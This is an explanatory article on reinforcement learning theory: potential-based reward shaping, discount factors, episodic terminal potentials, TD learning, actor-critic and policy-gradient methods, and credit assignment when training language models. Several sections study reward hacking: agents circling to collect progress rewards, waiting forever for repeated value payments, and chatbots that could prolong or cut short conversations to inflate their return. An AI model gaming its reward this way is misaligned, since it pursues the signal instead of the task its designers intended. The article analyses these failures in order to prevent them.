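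In the three-state example with V* as the potential, the second learner starts with 8.1 for both actions in A, 9 for all three in B and 10 for both in C. These values reflect how good each state is but don't distinguish between its actions. If the learner takes the reward of 2 and fully replaces its old estimate with the result, the entry for that action drops from 8.1 to 2. The first learner starts with zeros, and its entry for the same action also drops by 6.1, from 0 to −6.1.

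For a long-horizon learner, shaping adds information without changing the objective. The potential is a first guess about the values, which experience gradually corrects, but a bad guess can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that if the starting values are too low, a learner may take time exponential in the size of the problem to reach the goal even once. In deterministic environments, starting too high keeps that time polynomial. When the states are few enough to list, he recommends initializing the value table to the potential instead of shaping the reward.

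The equivalence fails for a zero-discount agent, because step 4 requires the γ in the shaped reward to match the γ in the learner's updates. Suppose two learners both use γ = 0 in their updates. One starts from V* and receives the raw rewards. It will overwrite its good starting values in A with 2 and 0, and end up taking the 2. The other receives rewards shaped with V* and γ = 0.9, and will go on every time. For this second learner, the potential is a permanent part of the reward and the only source of foresight, so experience isn't guaranteed to correct errors in the potential.

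### The potential of the last state

The telescoping proof dropped the term γᵀΦ(s_T) because the agent was acting forever. Most training happens in episodes that end, so the term stays. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that the leftover term can change the best policy, because the agent's actions affect which state it ends in.

In his example, an agent can finish in one of two goal states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the reward for entering the first goal is 1,000γ and the reward for entering the second is 100 + 10γ (the potential of the state before them is 0). For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent prefers the first goal, even though its original reward is 0.

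A single final state can cause the same problem. Suppose the end of the episode in the three-state example had a potential of 50 instead of 0. Before subtracting the potential of A, taking the 2 at once would be worth 2 + 0.9 × 50 = 47, and walking to the 10 would be worth 8.1 + 0.729 × 50 = 44.55. The agent would finish early to collect the potential sooner, as it would for any final potential above roughly 36.

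The infinite version doesn't have this problem. An agent that had to stay in the final state forever would lose (1 − γ) × 50 = 5 in shaping reward at each further step, and the discounted sum of those losses would cancel what it gained on arrival. When the episode stops, the agent keeps that gain because the later losses never occur.

Grześ solves this by setting the potential of an episode's last state to zero. He had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step, but that leaves over the potential of the second-to-last state instead. The state keeps its usual potential in any episode that passes through it and continues. Müller and Kudenko add that the rule also covers episodes that training cuts off after a fixed number of steps.

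V* meets the condition where a task really ends, because no reward follows and so the value is zero. At an artificial cut-off, V* is usually not zero, and whether a designer should set the potential to zero there depends on which problem they want to solve. Suppose training stops every episode after one step. If the potential of B is set to zero, going on from A earns a shaped reward of −8.1 and taking the 2 earns −6.1, so the agent takes the 2, which is optimal for the one-step problem. If B keeps its potential of 9, going on earns 0, so the agent continues towards the 10, which is optimal for the full problem.

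This leftover term lets an agent with a short horizon account for later rewards. Sun and colleagues train agents on the shaped rewards of only the next k steps. That sum equals the k original rewards, plus γᵏ times the estimated value of the state the agent reaches, minus the estimated value of the state it started from. The γᵏ term is a source of error for a long-horizon agent, but it gives a short-horizon agent all its information about rewards after the k steps. A zero-discount agent is the case k = 1.

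### Learning the potential along the way

V* is the ideal potential, but a designer who had it would already have solved the task. Zou and colleagues avoid this circularity by training on many related tasks, such as different mazes, to learn a potential that gives the agent a good start on a new task.

In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) study a single task and use the agent's current value estimate, multiplied by a constant η (eta), as the potential, which therefore improves as the agent learns. They prove that learning with a table of values converges if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The potential converges to η/(1 + η) times V*, and the agent's value estimate converges to the remaining 1/(1 + η) times V*. They also show that no fixed potential would produce the same sequence of updates, so Wiewiora's equivalence does not carry over.

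The proof covers only weak shaping when γ is high. At γ = 0.99, which the team used for its Atari games, η has to be below about 0.005, so the final potential is at most half a percent of V*. The best results came at η of about 2, roughly 400 times the proven limit. If the formula still held at η = 2, the potential would reach two thirds of V*.

At that setting, the typical score across 40 Atari games rose from about 45% to 60% of human level. With η chosen separately for each game, the method improved the score by more than 10% in 21 games and lowered it in 6. These per-game results overstate the method's benefit because the best of several settings was chosen after seeing the results, and each setting had only five runs per game. The aggregate curve uses one η for all games, so it is better evidence that shaping with a moving estimate can help.

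Researchers disagree about whether the guarantee of Ng and colleagues still holds when the potential changes. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that it does, and improves its potential throughout training. *Length Value Model* (2026) argues that, for language models, the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential and the policy change together, so it recommends training the potential first, then freezing it.

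Part of the disagreement is about when the potential changes. Adamczyk and colleagues note that Devlin and Kudenko let the potential vary from step to step within the task. The sum still telescopes in that case, as long as the same value of the potential is added when the agent enters a state and subtracted when it leaves. If a training update changes that value in between, the two terms don't cancel. Even if shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, the agent may not find it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews twelve families of methods and treats the relation between how fast the reward changes and how stable the learner stays as unresolved.

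Researchers have started to use the same formula more loosely to train language models. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) trains a model to write mathematical proofs that a computer program checks. The paper starts from an ideal reward whose potential depends on the value of the partial proof. This potential rises while the steps are valid, falls at the first error and stays constant afterwards. Since nobody knows the true values, the paper treats the formula as a model of good feedback and claims no guarantee from it.

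*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) deliberately departs from the theorem. It gives a model points for solving parts of a long problem. This matches potential shaping except at the last step of a failed attempt, where the model keeps its potential as partial credit. Partial credit can help a model that almost never solves the whole problem, because otherwise every failure would get the same score. But it also brings back Grześ's problem. If a full solution earns a reward of 1, a model that solves half the problems and makes no progress on the rest would average 0.5, while one that solves only 40% but gets half credit on every failure would average 0.7.

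## What goes wrong if the agent also looks ahead?

A designer who rewards the agent with Q* itself, instead of Q* minus V*, has to keep the agent's discount factor at 0. Each Q* value already includes all the reward the agent can get later, so an agent that adds up several of these rewards counts the same future reward again at every step.

Suppose the agent in the three-state example receives the Q* values from the table as rewards and also uses γ = 0.9. On the best route from A, it receives 8.1, 9 and 10. Each is worth 8.1 when discounted to the start, so the return is 24.3. But the route's only real reward is the 10 at C, which is worth 8.1 from A, so the agent has counted it three times. In general, an agent that follows the policy the values assume counts a reward k steps away k + 1 times.

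Counting the same reward repeatedly makes slow routes look better than fast ones. In B, going on adds 9, and taking the 10 one step later adds 0.9 × 10 = 9, for a total of 18. Waiting once before going on raises the total to 8.1 + 0.9 × 18 = 24.3, and waiting forever raises it to 8.1/(1 − 0.9) = 81. So the agent waits at every step and never reaches C.

The waiting agent also gets credit for a reward it never collects. The estimate of 8.1 is based on the agent waiting only once, but it waits again, and the designer gives it another 8.1 for the same forecast.

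The table compares three ways of paying an agent in B.

| Payment | Waiting forever, γ = 0.9 | Going on and taking the 10, γ = 0.9 | Choice at γ = 0.9 | Choice at γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raw reward | 0 | 9 | go on | take 3 |
| Q* | 81 | 18 | wait | go on |
| Q* − V* (shaped reward) | −9 | 0 | go on | go on |

With the shaped reward, the agent gets −0.9 each time it waits. Waiting forever gives a discounted total of −9, which matches the value the agent gives up by never taking the 10. The agent can't gain from any loop, because every shaped reward is at most 0 on average.

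The practical rule is to use the value itself as the reward only if the agent has γ = 0, and to use the change in value for an agent with any γ. At γ = 0 the two rewards lead to the same choices, because V* of the present state is the same for every action. Rewarding the value itself is simpler, because the designer doesn't need to estimate the value of the present state, but rewarding the change is safer if the designer can't be sure how far ahead the agent looks.

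### Small discount factors

An agent that receives Q* may still behave well if its discount factor is small but not zero, though how small it has to be depends on the problem. In B, the agent goes on at γ = 0.3, where going on is worth 12 and waiting forever is worth 11.6. At γ = 0.4 it waits, because going on is worth 13 and waiting forever is worth 13.5. It switches at about γ = 0.35.

That limit gets lower as the designer gives more weight to the long term. If the designer computes Q* with a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the values are 9.9 for going on and 9.801 for waiting, and the agent starts to wait once its own γ passes about 0.10. If the designer uses a discount factor of 1, both actions have a value of 10, and any positive γ makes the agent wait.

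If every payment lies between 0 and M, all the payments after the present one add at most γM/(1 − γ), so an action that leads the others by more than that remains the best choice. In B the lead is 0.9 and M is 10, so this general guarantee covers discount factors only up to about 0.08, well below the true limit of 0.35. A designer rarely knows the smallest lead in a real problem, and without further information only γ = 0 is safe.

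### Paying for progress

A designer can make a similar mistake without using a value estimate, as the cyclist from the previous section shows. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained it to stay upright and ride to a goal at the same time. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap, it earned a reward while moving closer to the goal and received no penalty while moving away.

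Such a reward is half of a shaped reward, without the matching charge for losing ground.

In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015), Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the problem in a 20-by-20 grid. The agent had to travel from one corner to the opposite one, and received an extra reward of 1 for every step right or down. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, its performance got worse with time because it learned to collect the extra reward in a loop instead of going to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, stepping right and left forever earns 1 on every second step, for a discounted total of about 50. Going straight to the goal earns 1 on each of about 40 steps, for a discounted total of a little over 30.

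The same kind of reward did less damage in the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. There the agent is supposed to keep going as long as possible, so a loop is often the right behaviour.

Harutyunyan and colleagues also proposed a way to turn any such reward into a difference of potentials automatically, by learning a second value function alongside the agent's own. It sped up learning, and they claimed that it left the best policy unchanged. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-wrote, showed that the claim was wrong because an agent trained this way can settle on a worse policy. The team found a correction that restored the guarantee, but good advice then no longer sped up learning. They instead proposed biasing the agent's choice of actions towards the advice early in training, then letting the bias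 fade to zero.

### Human feedback as a value signal

A person who presses a "good" key when a robot turns towards the door is judging the turn by where it leads, so the key press is closer to a value than to an ordinary reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone asked which discount factor suits such feedback.

Earlier projects had all discounted future reward more heavily than is normal in reinforcement learning, mostly with discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9. One used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only about 13% of its value. Knox and Stone's method, TAMER, used a discount factor of 0. It fits a model to the trainer's key presses and picks the action with the highest predicted reward.

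Knox and Stone expected high discount factors to fail because human trainers are generous. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had given more positive than negative reward, including eight whose Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game. In most tasks, an agent can return to a state it has left, so with generous feedback some loop will probably earn more positive than negative reward. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. At γ = 1 its return is infinite, so no reward for reaching the goal can match it. At γ = 0.99, a loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step still has a return of about 50.

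Knox and Stone first tested this on mountain car, a standard problem in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to climb one of them. They took the reward models that 19 trainers had produced in an earlier experiment and trained new agents on each, with discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. At γ = 1, the agent never reached the goal within the 400-step limit with any of the 19 models. At γ = 0.99, it never did with 18 of them. For every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. They watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and all five were going in loops.

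The trainers in that experiment taught agents with γ = 0, and might have given different feedback to a more far-sighted agent. So in a second experiment, 42 people recruited online each taught an agent that already used one of five discount factors (0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1). The agent had to cross a 30-cell maze, and it updated its plan many times per second as feedback came in.

Agents reached the goal less often as the discount factor rose. The differences between 0 and 0.9 and between 0 and 1 were statistically significant. The difference between 0 and 0.7 was not, but those groups had only 10 and 8 people. After training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained a loop with a positive total reward. Some people had tried to adapt, including one in the γ = 0.9 group who reported that only the punishment key seemed to work.

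These results are good evidence against adding up human reward in tasks that end at a goal. They are weaker evidence that the feedback contained foresight, because a trainer who pressed the positive key at random would also create loops that earn positive reward. The better evidence for foresight is that agents with γ = 0 did best. The shortest route through the maze took 19 steps, and an agent that considers only its next reward can't follow it reliably unless the feedback on each step favors the right move.

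Summing human reward can work if the task never ends. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014), the agent went back to the start after reaching the goal, and the rewards on the next trip counted towards its return. With this setup, agents performed well at every discount factor below 1, including 0.99.

In the three-state example, suppose the designer still gives Q* as the reward, but every ending sends the agent back to A. At γ = 0.9, waiting in B forever is still worth 81, but repeatedly going through C and A is now worth about 90.6. Finishing no longer cuts the agent off from later rewards, and the rewards on the route to the 10 are higher on average than the reward for waiting.

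Knox and Stone wanted a longer horizon because at γ = 0 the agent learns from the feedback which action to take in each situation but not what the goal is, so the trainer has to guide every step. An agent that has learned where the goal is can find another route when something blocks the usual one, and may find a better route than the trainer knows. Knox and Stone's tests with the endless task supported this. But the method worked well only when the agent could plan over the whole maze. When it mostly updated its values for states near its current position, as many practical algorithms do, the generous feedback caused problems again.

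### Mistaking the change in value for a reward

Knox later identified a case in which developers may be using the change in value as the reward without knowing it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour or pairs of chatbot replies. The developers fit a function that gives the preferred clip a higher total score, then use it as the reward. This assumes that people prefer the clip in which the agent collects more reward.

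Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that people judge the decisions instead. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step, and two clips each show two steps, so both total −2. If the agent in the first clip is on the best route to the goal and the agent in the second is making choices that will lose it 4 more points, most people would prefer the first clip. In 2022, some of the same researchers had found that this model fits a set of real human preferences better than the usual one.

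If people do judge this way, the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage, Q* − V*, which is the shaped reward from the previous section. If the fit were perfect, developers could therefore safely use it as a reward at any discount factor.

However, a fitted function can be off by a constant, and comparisons between equally long clips can't detect this error because it changes both totals by the same amount. In the three-state example, adding 2 to every shaped reward gives the agent 1.1 per step for waiting in B. At γ = 0.9, waiting forever is then worth 11, while going on and finishing is worth 3.8. Subtracting 4 from every shaped reward has the opposite effect. The agent in A takes the 2, for a return of −10.1, because walking to the 10 now gives −10.84. The constant doesn't affect an agent with γ = 0 in either case, because it adds the same amount to every action.

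Knox and colleagues tested two agents on 90 small grid worlds, using preferences simulated from their own model. One agent acted greedily on the fitted function, and the other treated it as a reward and maximized its undiscounted sum. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs, which used different amounts and kinds of preference data.

They predicted these differences from the most profitable loop in each grid world. If the loop's total was positive, the summing agent would never finish, even where it should. If the total was negative, the agent would always finish, even where it should keep going. This rule correctly predicted which agent did better in 73 of the 75 cases, and in the other two both agents were close to optimal.

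The mistake was therefore usually harmless in these tests, but the grid worlds were small and the simulated people judged exactly as the theory assumes. When the researchers shifted the fitted scores so that the best action in every state scored exactly 0, the two agents performed the same. They advise against this shift in practice because it could change the best policy if people were judging by reward. Instead, they suggest extending the clips with steps after the end of an episode, each with a reward of 0. This brought the best scores closer to 0 but did not fully correct them. If the developers are confident that the scores are advantages, acting greedily on them is simpler and needs no further training.

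Knox and colleagues interpret the training of chatbots such as ChatGPT in the same way. Developers fit a reward model to comparisons of single replies, then train the chatbot as if each reply were a separate task, which amounts to γ = 0 from one turn of the conversation to the next. With ordinary rewards, this would ignore the rest of the conversation. If the raters' judgements are advantages, γ = 0 is the right choice. The training code is the same in either case, so the method's success doesn't show which interpretation is correct.

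If raters judge only the reply in front of them, a chatbot with γ = 0 gets no foresight from their scores. Training the chatbot on whole conversations with the same reward model would bring back the problem of the unknown constant. The chatbot could raise its return by prolonging the conversation if a typical reply scored above zero, or by ending it early if a typical reply scored below zero. A later section covers experiments that vary the agent's horizon while an overseer judges its actions.

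## How does the future get into the estimate, and does ordinary training already work this way?

The value estimates so far came from outside the agent. Stockfish labelled the chess positions, human raters judged the replies, and in the three-state example we worked backwards from the 10. An agent that learns on its own has only the states it passed through, the actions it took and the rewards it received to learn from. It can wait for the full return and fit its estimate to that, or it can correct each estimate towards the estimate for the next state.

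### Fitting the returns that occurred

A Monte Carlo learner waits until the episode ends. It then works out the return G that followed each state it visited, and moves its estimate for that state part of the way there:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(G − V(s))

The step size α is a number from 0 to 1. At α = 1 the learner replaces its old estimate with the latest return, and with a smaller α it averages over many episodes. If the estimate is a neural network, training it is ordinary regression, with the state as the input and the return as the target.

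Suppose the agent in the three-state example walks from A through B to C and receives the reward of 10. The returns are 8.1 from A, 9 from B and 10 from C, so with α = 1 the learner's estimates for all three states are correct after one episode.

When chance affects the outcome, each return includes the luck of every later step, so a learner that waits for full returns needs many episodes to average it out. It also learns nothing until the episode is over, which is a problem if the episode is very long or never ends.

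### Learning from the next estimate

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gave the first formal analysis of temporal-difference (TD) learning. His example is a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. On Monday the forecast is 50%, and on Tuesday it is 75%. A learner that fits outcomes waits until Saturday, then moves Monday's forecast up or down depending on the weather. A TD learner raises its forecast for days like Monday as soon as it has Tuesday's forecast, which concerns the same event and uses more information.

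With rewards and a discount factor, the rule becomes:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γV(s′) − V(s))

The part in brackets is the TD error. Researchers call this kind of update bootstrapping because the target r + γV(s′) contains the learner's own estimate.

The table shows what happens in the three-state example if the agent takes the path A, B, C in every episode, with α = 1, γ = 0.9 and all values starting at 0.

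| Episode | TD error at A | TD error at B | TD error at C | V(A), V(B), V(C) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0, 0, 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0, 9, 10 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 | 8.1, 9, 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.1, 9, 10 |

In the first episode, the agent leaves A and B while the estimates ahead are still 0, so only C's value changes. In the second, B's value becomes 9 because C, the next state, now has a value of 10. In the third, A's value becomes 8.1. The learner never compares states more than one step apart, but after three episodes V(A) reflects a reward two steps later.

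Monte Carlo learning needed one episode for this and TD learning needed three, and the gap grows with the length of the path. However, Sutton showed that the two methods are closely related. The Monte Carlo error G − V(s) equals the discounted sum of the TD errors from s to the end of the episode. From A, that sum is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 in the first episode and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 in the second, and both equal the return from A minus the old V(A) of 0. A learner that passes every TD error back in full to all the earlier states therefore makes the Monte Carlo correction, but can do it a little at a time. Sutton estimated that this often takes only 1/M of the memory and peak computing speed, where M is the length of the longest episode. His TD(λ) methods pass each error back with a weight that shrinks by a factor of λ per step. At λ = 1 this matches Monte Carlo, and at λ = 0 only the most recent state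 changes, as in the table.

TD learning can also make better use of noisy data. Suppose that taking the 10 in C works only half the time and otherwise earns nothing, and that the learner has visited C often enough to know that it is worth 5. The agent then enters C once from a new state, D, and gets the 10. A Monte Carlo learner would value D at 0.9 × 10 = 9. A TD learner would use what it has learned from all its visits to C and value D at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is correct.

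Sutton proved a version of this for estimates that are linear in the state's features. If such a learner trains repeatedly on a fixed set of episodes, the λ = 0 method converges to the values that would be correct if the transition frequencies in the data were the true ones. Fitting outcomes converges to the values with the smallest error on the data, which are generally different. The advantage of the λ = 0 method depends on the state including everything about the past that affects what happens next. If passing through D changed the odds in C (say D held a key that C needed), the value of C averaged over all earlier visits would be the wrong target for D.

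When estimates are corrected towards one another, at least one of them also needs to be tied to a known value. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 adjusted its evaluation of each position towards its evaluation of the next, but it gave no position a definite value, even at the end of a game. Sutton pointed out that a function that gives every position the same score satisfies such a rule perfectly. Samuel found that his program sometimes got worse during long periods of self-play, and that setting its largest weight to zero got it improving again. Sutton suspected that the program had drifted towards evaluations that changed little from move to move and had little to do with winning. In the three-state example, the actual reward of 10 prevents this drift.

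The same idea works for action values. Q-learning, the method in Wiewiora's proof, goes back to Chris Watkins in 1989. Written as a formula, its rule is:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Murphy classes Q-learning as off-policy. Its target assumes that the agent will next take the action with the highest estimated value, whatever it actually does. The rule for V is on-policy, because it estimates the value of the behaviour that produced the data. If the agent usually takes the 3 in B, its V(B) will settle near 3, while Q-learning's estimate for going on will still reach 9, as long as the agent sometimes goes on and takes the 10.

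### The TD error as a one-step reward

The TD error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), is the shaped reward of Ng and colleagues with the current value estimate as the potential. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) made this identity explicit in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. A TD learner therefore computes a shaped reward for every action it takes, even if nobody intended to shape the rewards.

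Actor-critic methods use the TD error to train a policy. The critic is the value estimate, and the actor is a separate policy. Training makes an action more likely if its TD error was positive and less likely if it was negative. *Natural-Gradient Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) describes these methods as approximating, while the agent acts, the classical procedure of evaluating a policy and then improving it.

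In the simplest actor-critic, the actor learns from each action's one-step TD error, which includes no later rewards. It is therefore a zero-discount agent with a shaped reward, like the one in the earlier section, except that the shaping potential changes as the critic learns. When the critic's values are all 0, taking the 2 in A gives a TD error of 2 and going on gives 0, so the actor learns to prefer the 2, as it would on raw rewards. With the values from the last row of the table, taking the 2 gives −6.1 and going on still gives 0, so it learns to prefer going on. The actor's learning rule is the same in both cases, so the change in its preference comes entirely from the critic.

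This also means that, early in training, the actor may settle on the 2 before the critic has learned about B and C. The agent then stops visiting B and C, so the critic never learns about them.

Schulman and colleagues show that when the critic is right about the current policy, the TD error equals, on average, Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), the advantage of the action over the policy's usual behaviour in that state. If the critic is wrong, the TD error is a biased estimate of the advantage. A later section covers the effects of this bias.

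### Why one-step training follows the long-horizon gradient

An actor-critic makes approximations at every stage, but the one-step signal is not itself an approximation when the policy improves in small steps. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues proved the underlying result in 1999, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*.

Take a policy with adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. The gradient of its expected return J is the direction in which a small change to θ raises the return fastest. Working it out seems to require knowing how a change in the policy alters which states the agent will reach. The policy gradient theorem removes that requirement:

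gradient of J = Σ over s of d^π(s) × Σ over a of [gradient of π(a|s)] × Q^π(s, a)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and d^π(s) is how often the agent visits s under its current policy, with later visits discounted. The formula has no term for the change in d^π. The proof below assumes a fixed starting state.

1. V^π(s) is the average of Q^π(s, a) over the actions that the policy might take in s.
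2. A small change in θ alters this average in two ways. It shifts the probabilities of the actions in s, and it alters the Q^π values, because the agent will also behave differently later.
3. Once the agent has taken action a in s, the immediate reward and the chances of reaching each next state don't depend on the policy. So Q^π(s, a) changes only through γV^π(s′).
4. The change in V^π(s′) splits in the same two ways, and so on for every later state. Each state that the agent might reach contributes the shift in its own action probabilities times its own Q^π values, weighted by the discounted chance of getting there. The sum of these contributions is the formula.

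Suppose we freeze the present policy's values and visit frequencies and reduce the problem to a single step. A state is drawn from d^π, the agent chooses one action and receives the frozen Q^π(s, a) as its reward, and the episode ends. This is a contextual bandit, or equivalently a zero-discount problem with Q^π as the reward. Its expected reward depends on θ only through the action probabilities, so at the present policy it has exactly the same gradient as the long-horizon problem.

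The match holds only at that point. In the three-state example, suppose the agent continues from A with probability p and from B with probability q, otherwise takes the reward on offer, and always takes the 10 in C. Its expected return from A is 2(1 − p) + 0.9p(3 + 6q), which is 3.7 at p = q = 0.5. At that point, the reward in the frozen problem rises by 3.4 per unit of p and 2.7 per unit of q, and the real return has the same slopes. If both probabilities rise by 0.01, the frozen problem predicts a gain of 0.061, and the real gain is 0.0615. If both rise to 1, the predicted gain is 3.05, and the real gain is 4.4.

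The frozen problem misses 1.35 because each change makes the other more valuable. Going on from A is worth more if the agent will also go on from B, and a good choice in B matters more if the agent gets there more often. The frozen values are too low in this case, but they can be too high in others, so the learner has to re-estimate them after each policy change. The convergence proof by Sutton and colleagues assumes that the values are refitted at every policy step and that the steps shrink at a suitable rate. It guarantees only that the gradient goes to zero, so the result can be a local optimum, which no small change improves, rather than the best policy overall.

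Like the shaping theorem, the policy gradient theorem allows the value estimate to be off by any amount that depends only on the state. Adding a function of the state to Q^π leaves the gradient unchanged, because the action probabilities in a state always add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others by the same total. The estimate only has to get the relative values of the actions in each state right. Sutton and colleagues recommend subtracting the best available estimate of V^π, which leaves the average gradient unchanged but can make individual samples much less noisy.

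### How much to trust the critic

The true Q^π is unknown, so a method has to use a substitute. The oldest choice, in Williams's REINFORCE algorithm, is the return the agent actually received. This is right on average but noisy, and Sutton and colleagues noted that REINFORCE learned much more slowly than methods with a learned value function. At the other extreme, the TD error uses the actual reward from only one step and relies on the critic's estimate for the rest.

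Schulman and colleagues put a dial between the two. Their generalized advantage estimator scores an action by its own TD error plus the later ones, each weighted by another factor of γλ:

advantage estimate = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

Here δ₀ is the TD error of the current step, δ₁ is the TD error of the next step, and so on. At λ = 0 only δ₀ remains. At λ = 1 the sum telescopes into the observed return minus V(s). The TD errors are shaped rewards, so λ discounts them further, on top of γ. An actor with λ = 0 has a discount factor of zero on shaped rewards, and raising λ lengthens the horizon over which it adds them up.

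The table shows the score for going on from A, computed from the TD errors in the earlier table. The score for taking the 2 is 2 in all three episodes, whatever λ is, because V(A) is still 0.

| Episode | Critic's V(B), V(C) at the start | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 2.03 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 0, 10 | 0 | 4.05 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 9, 10 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

With λ = 0, the actor favours the 2 until the critic has learned the value of B, whereas with λ = 1 it gets the right answer from the first episode. Once the critic is right about B and C, λ no longer matters. More generally, λ makes no difference on average once the critic is correct, because later TD errors then average zero whatever the agent does now.

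A high λ makes the score noisier, because the score then includes the luck of many later steps. Schulman and colleagues regard bias as more harmful than noise, because more data averages out noise but can't remove bias, and a biased signal may lead to a policy that isn't even locally optimal. They use both γ and λ to trade bias against noise. A γ below 1 biases the gradient of the undiscounted return even if the critic is perfect, while a λ below 1 does so only if the critic is wrong. In their experiments, the best λ was much lower than the best γ, as they would expect with a reasonably accurate critic. Simulated two-legged and four-legged robots learned to run with this method, and the two-legged one also learned to stand up from the ground. The two-legged tasks took the equivalent of one to two weeks of real time.

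### Where one-step improvement gets stuck

An agent that follows the true gradient of the long-run return can still be short-sighted in one sense. DeWeese and Qu (2026), in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, call the policy gradient myopic because Q^π measures the result of changing one action and then returning to the old policy. They note that the formula looks almost the same as the gradient for a bandit, with Q^π in place of the immediate cost. If two changes help only when made together, each can look bad by itself.

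The three-state example has this problem if the immediate reward at A is 4 instead of 2. Suppose the agent starts out taking the 4 in A and would take the 3 in B. Going on from A is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to this agent, so it keeps taking the 4. Changing its choice in B doesn't affect its return, because it never gets there. Making both changes would earn 8.1, but no small step towards them raises its return. An agent that started some of its episodes in B would learn to go on from B, and going on from A would then be worth more than taking the 4.

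DeWeese and Qu focus on cases where even good exploration doesn't help because the agent can't choose freely in each state. In their main example, an agent moves between a left state and a right state. It gets a reward of −2 for changing state, −1 for each step it stays on the left, and 0 for staying on the right. The discount factor is 0.8. The agent can't tell the states apart, so it must use the same probability of moving right in both.

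An agent that always moves left gets a total penalty of 5 from the left state and 6 from the right one. If it moves right once from the left state and then always moves left again, its total penalty is 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8. This is worse than 5, so the gradient pushes the agent back towards always moving left, even though always moving right would give a total penalty of only 2 from the left state.

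If the agent could tell the states apart, it would get out in two rounds. It would first learn to stay in the right state, because staying there once has a cost of 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, which is less than 6. The right state would then have a cost of zero, so moving there from the left would have a total cost of 2, and the agent would learn that too.

The trap arises because the agent draws its actions independently at each step. If it moves right with a tiny probability ε, it moves right twice in a row with probability ε², which becomes negligible compared with ε as ε shrinks. The gradient therefore contains no information about moving right more than once in a row.

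As a remedy, DeWeese and Qu let the agent draw a complete rule of behaviour at random (here, always left or always right) and keep it for k steps before drawing again. In the two-state example, the trap disappears at k = 3. They prove that in general, every point where this method can get stuck is within 8γᵏg/(1 − γ) of the best fixed rule, where g is the largest possible cost per step. This bound shrinks exponentially with k, but no two rules can differ by more than 2g/(1 − γ), so it adds no information until γᵏ falls below a quarter, which takes 138 steps at γ = 0.99. The gradient also takes more computation as k grows.

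The evidence consists of proofs and very small simulations, and DeWeese and Qu leave larger tests to future work. The result matters in practice because many agents see only part of their surroundings or share control with other agents that have different information. Combined with the equivalence, it means that a zero-discount agent rewarded with Q^π and a long-horizon agent that follows its policy gradient get stuck at the same policies.

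### Language models in 2026

A language model that learns to solve problems can be described as a long-horizon agent. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and γ is usually 1. The reward often comes only at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. V^π of a half-written answer is then the probability that the model will finish it correctly.

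Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 69 papers on how such training assigns credit. Early work with human feedback usually used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an actor-critic method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Replies were about 500 tokens long, and a learned critic estimated a value for each token. Answers to hard mathematics problems later grew to 30,000 tokens or more. Models that act as agents, for example by browsing the web or fixing software, now often take 10 to 100 turns and use hundreds of thousands of tokens before anyone can tell whether they succeeded, and their intermediate steps are hard to check. Of the 42 methods that Zhang examined in full, 32 were designed to handle these problems.

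Critics are poor at tracking how the chance of success changes as an answer unfolds. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated the true values by Monte Carlo, having the model finish the same partial answer many times and counting the successes. A PPO critic got the direction of change between points along the answer right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, which is no better than chance. In one case, the model's chance of success fell by 0.99 when it wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution, while the critic's estimate rose slightly.

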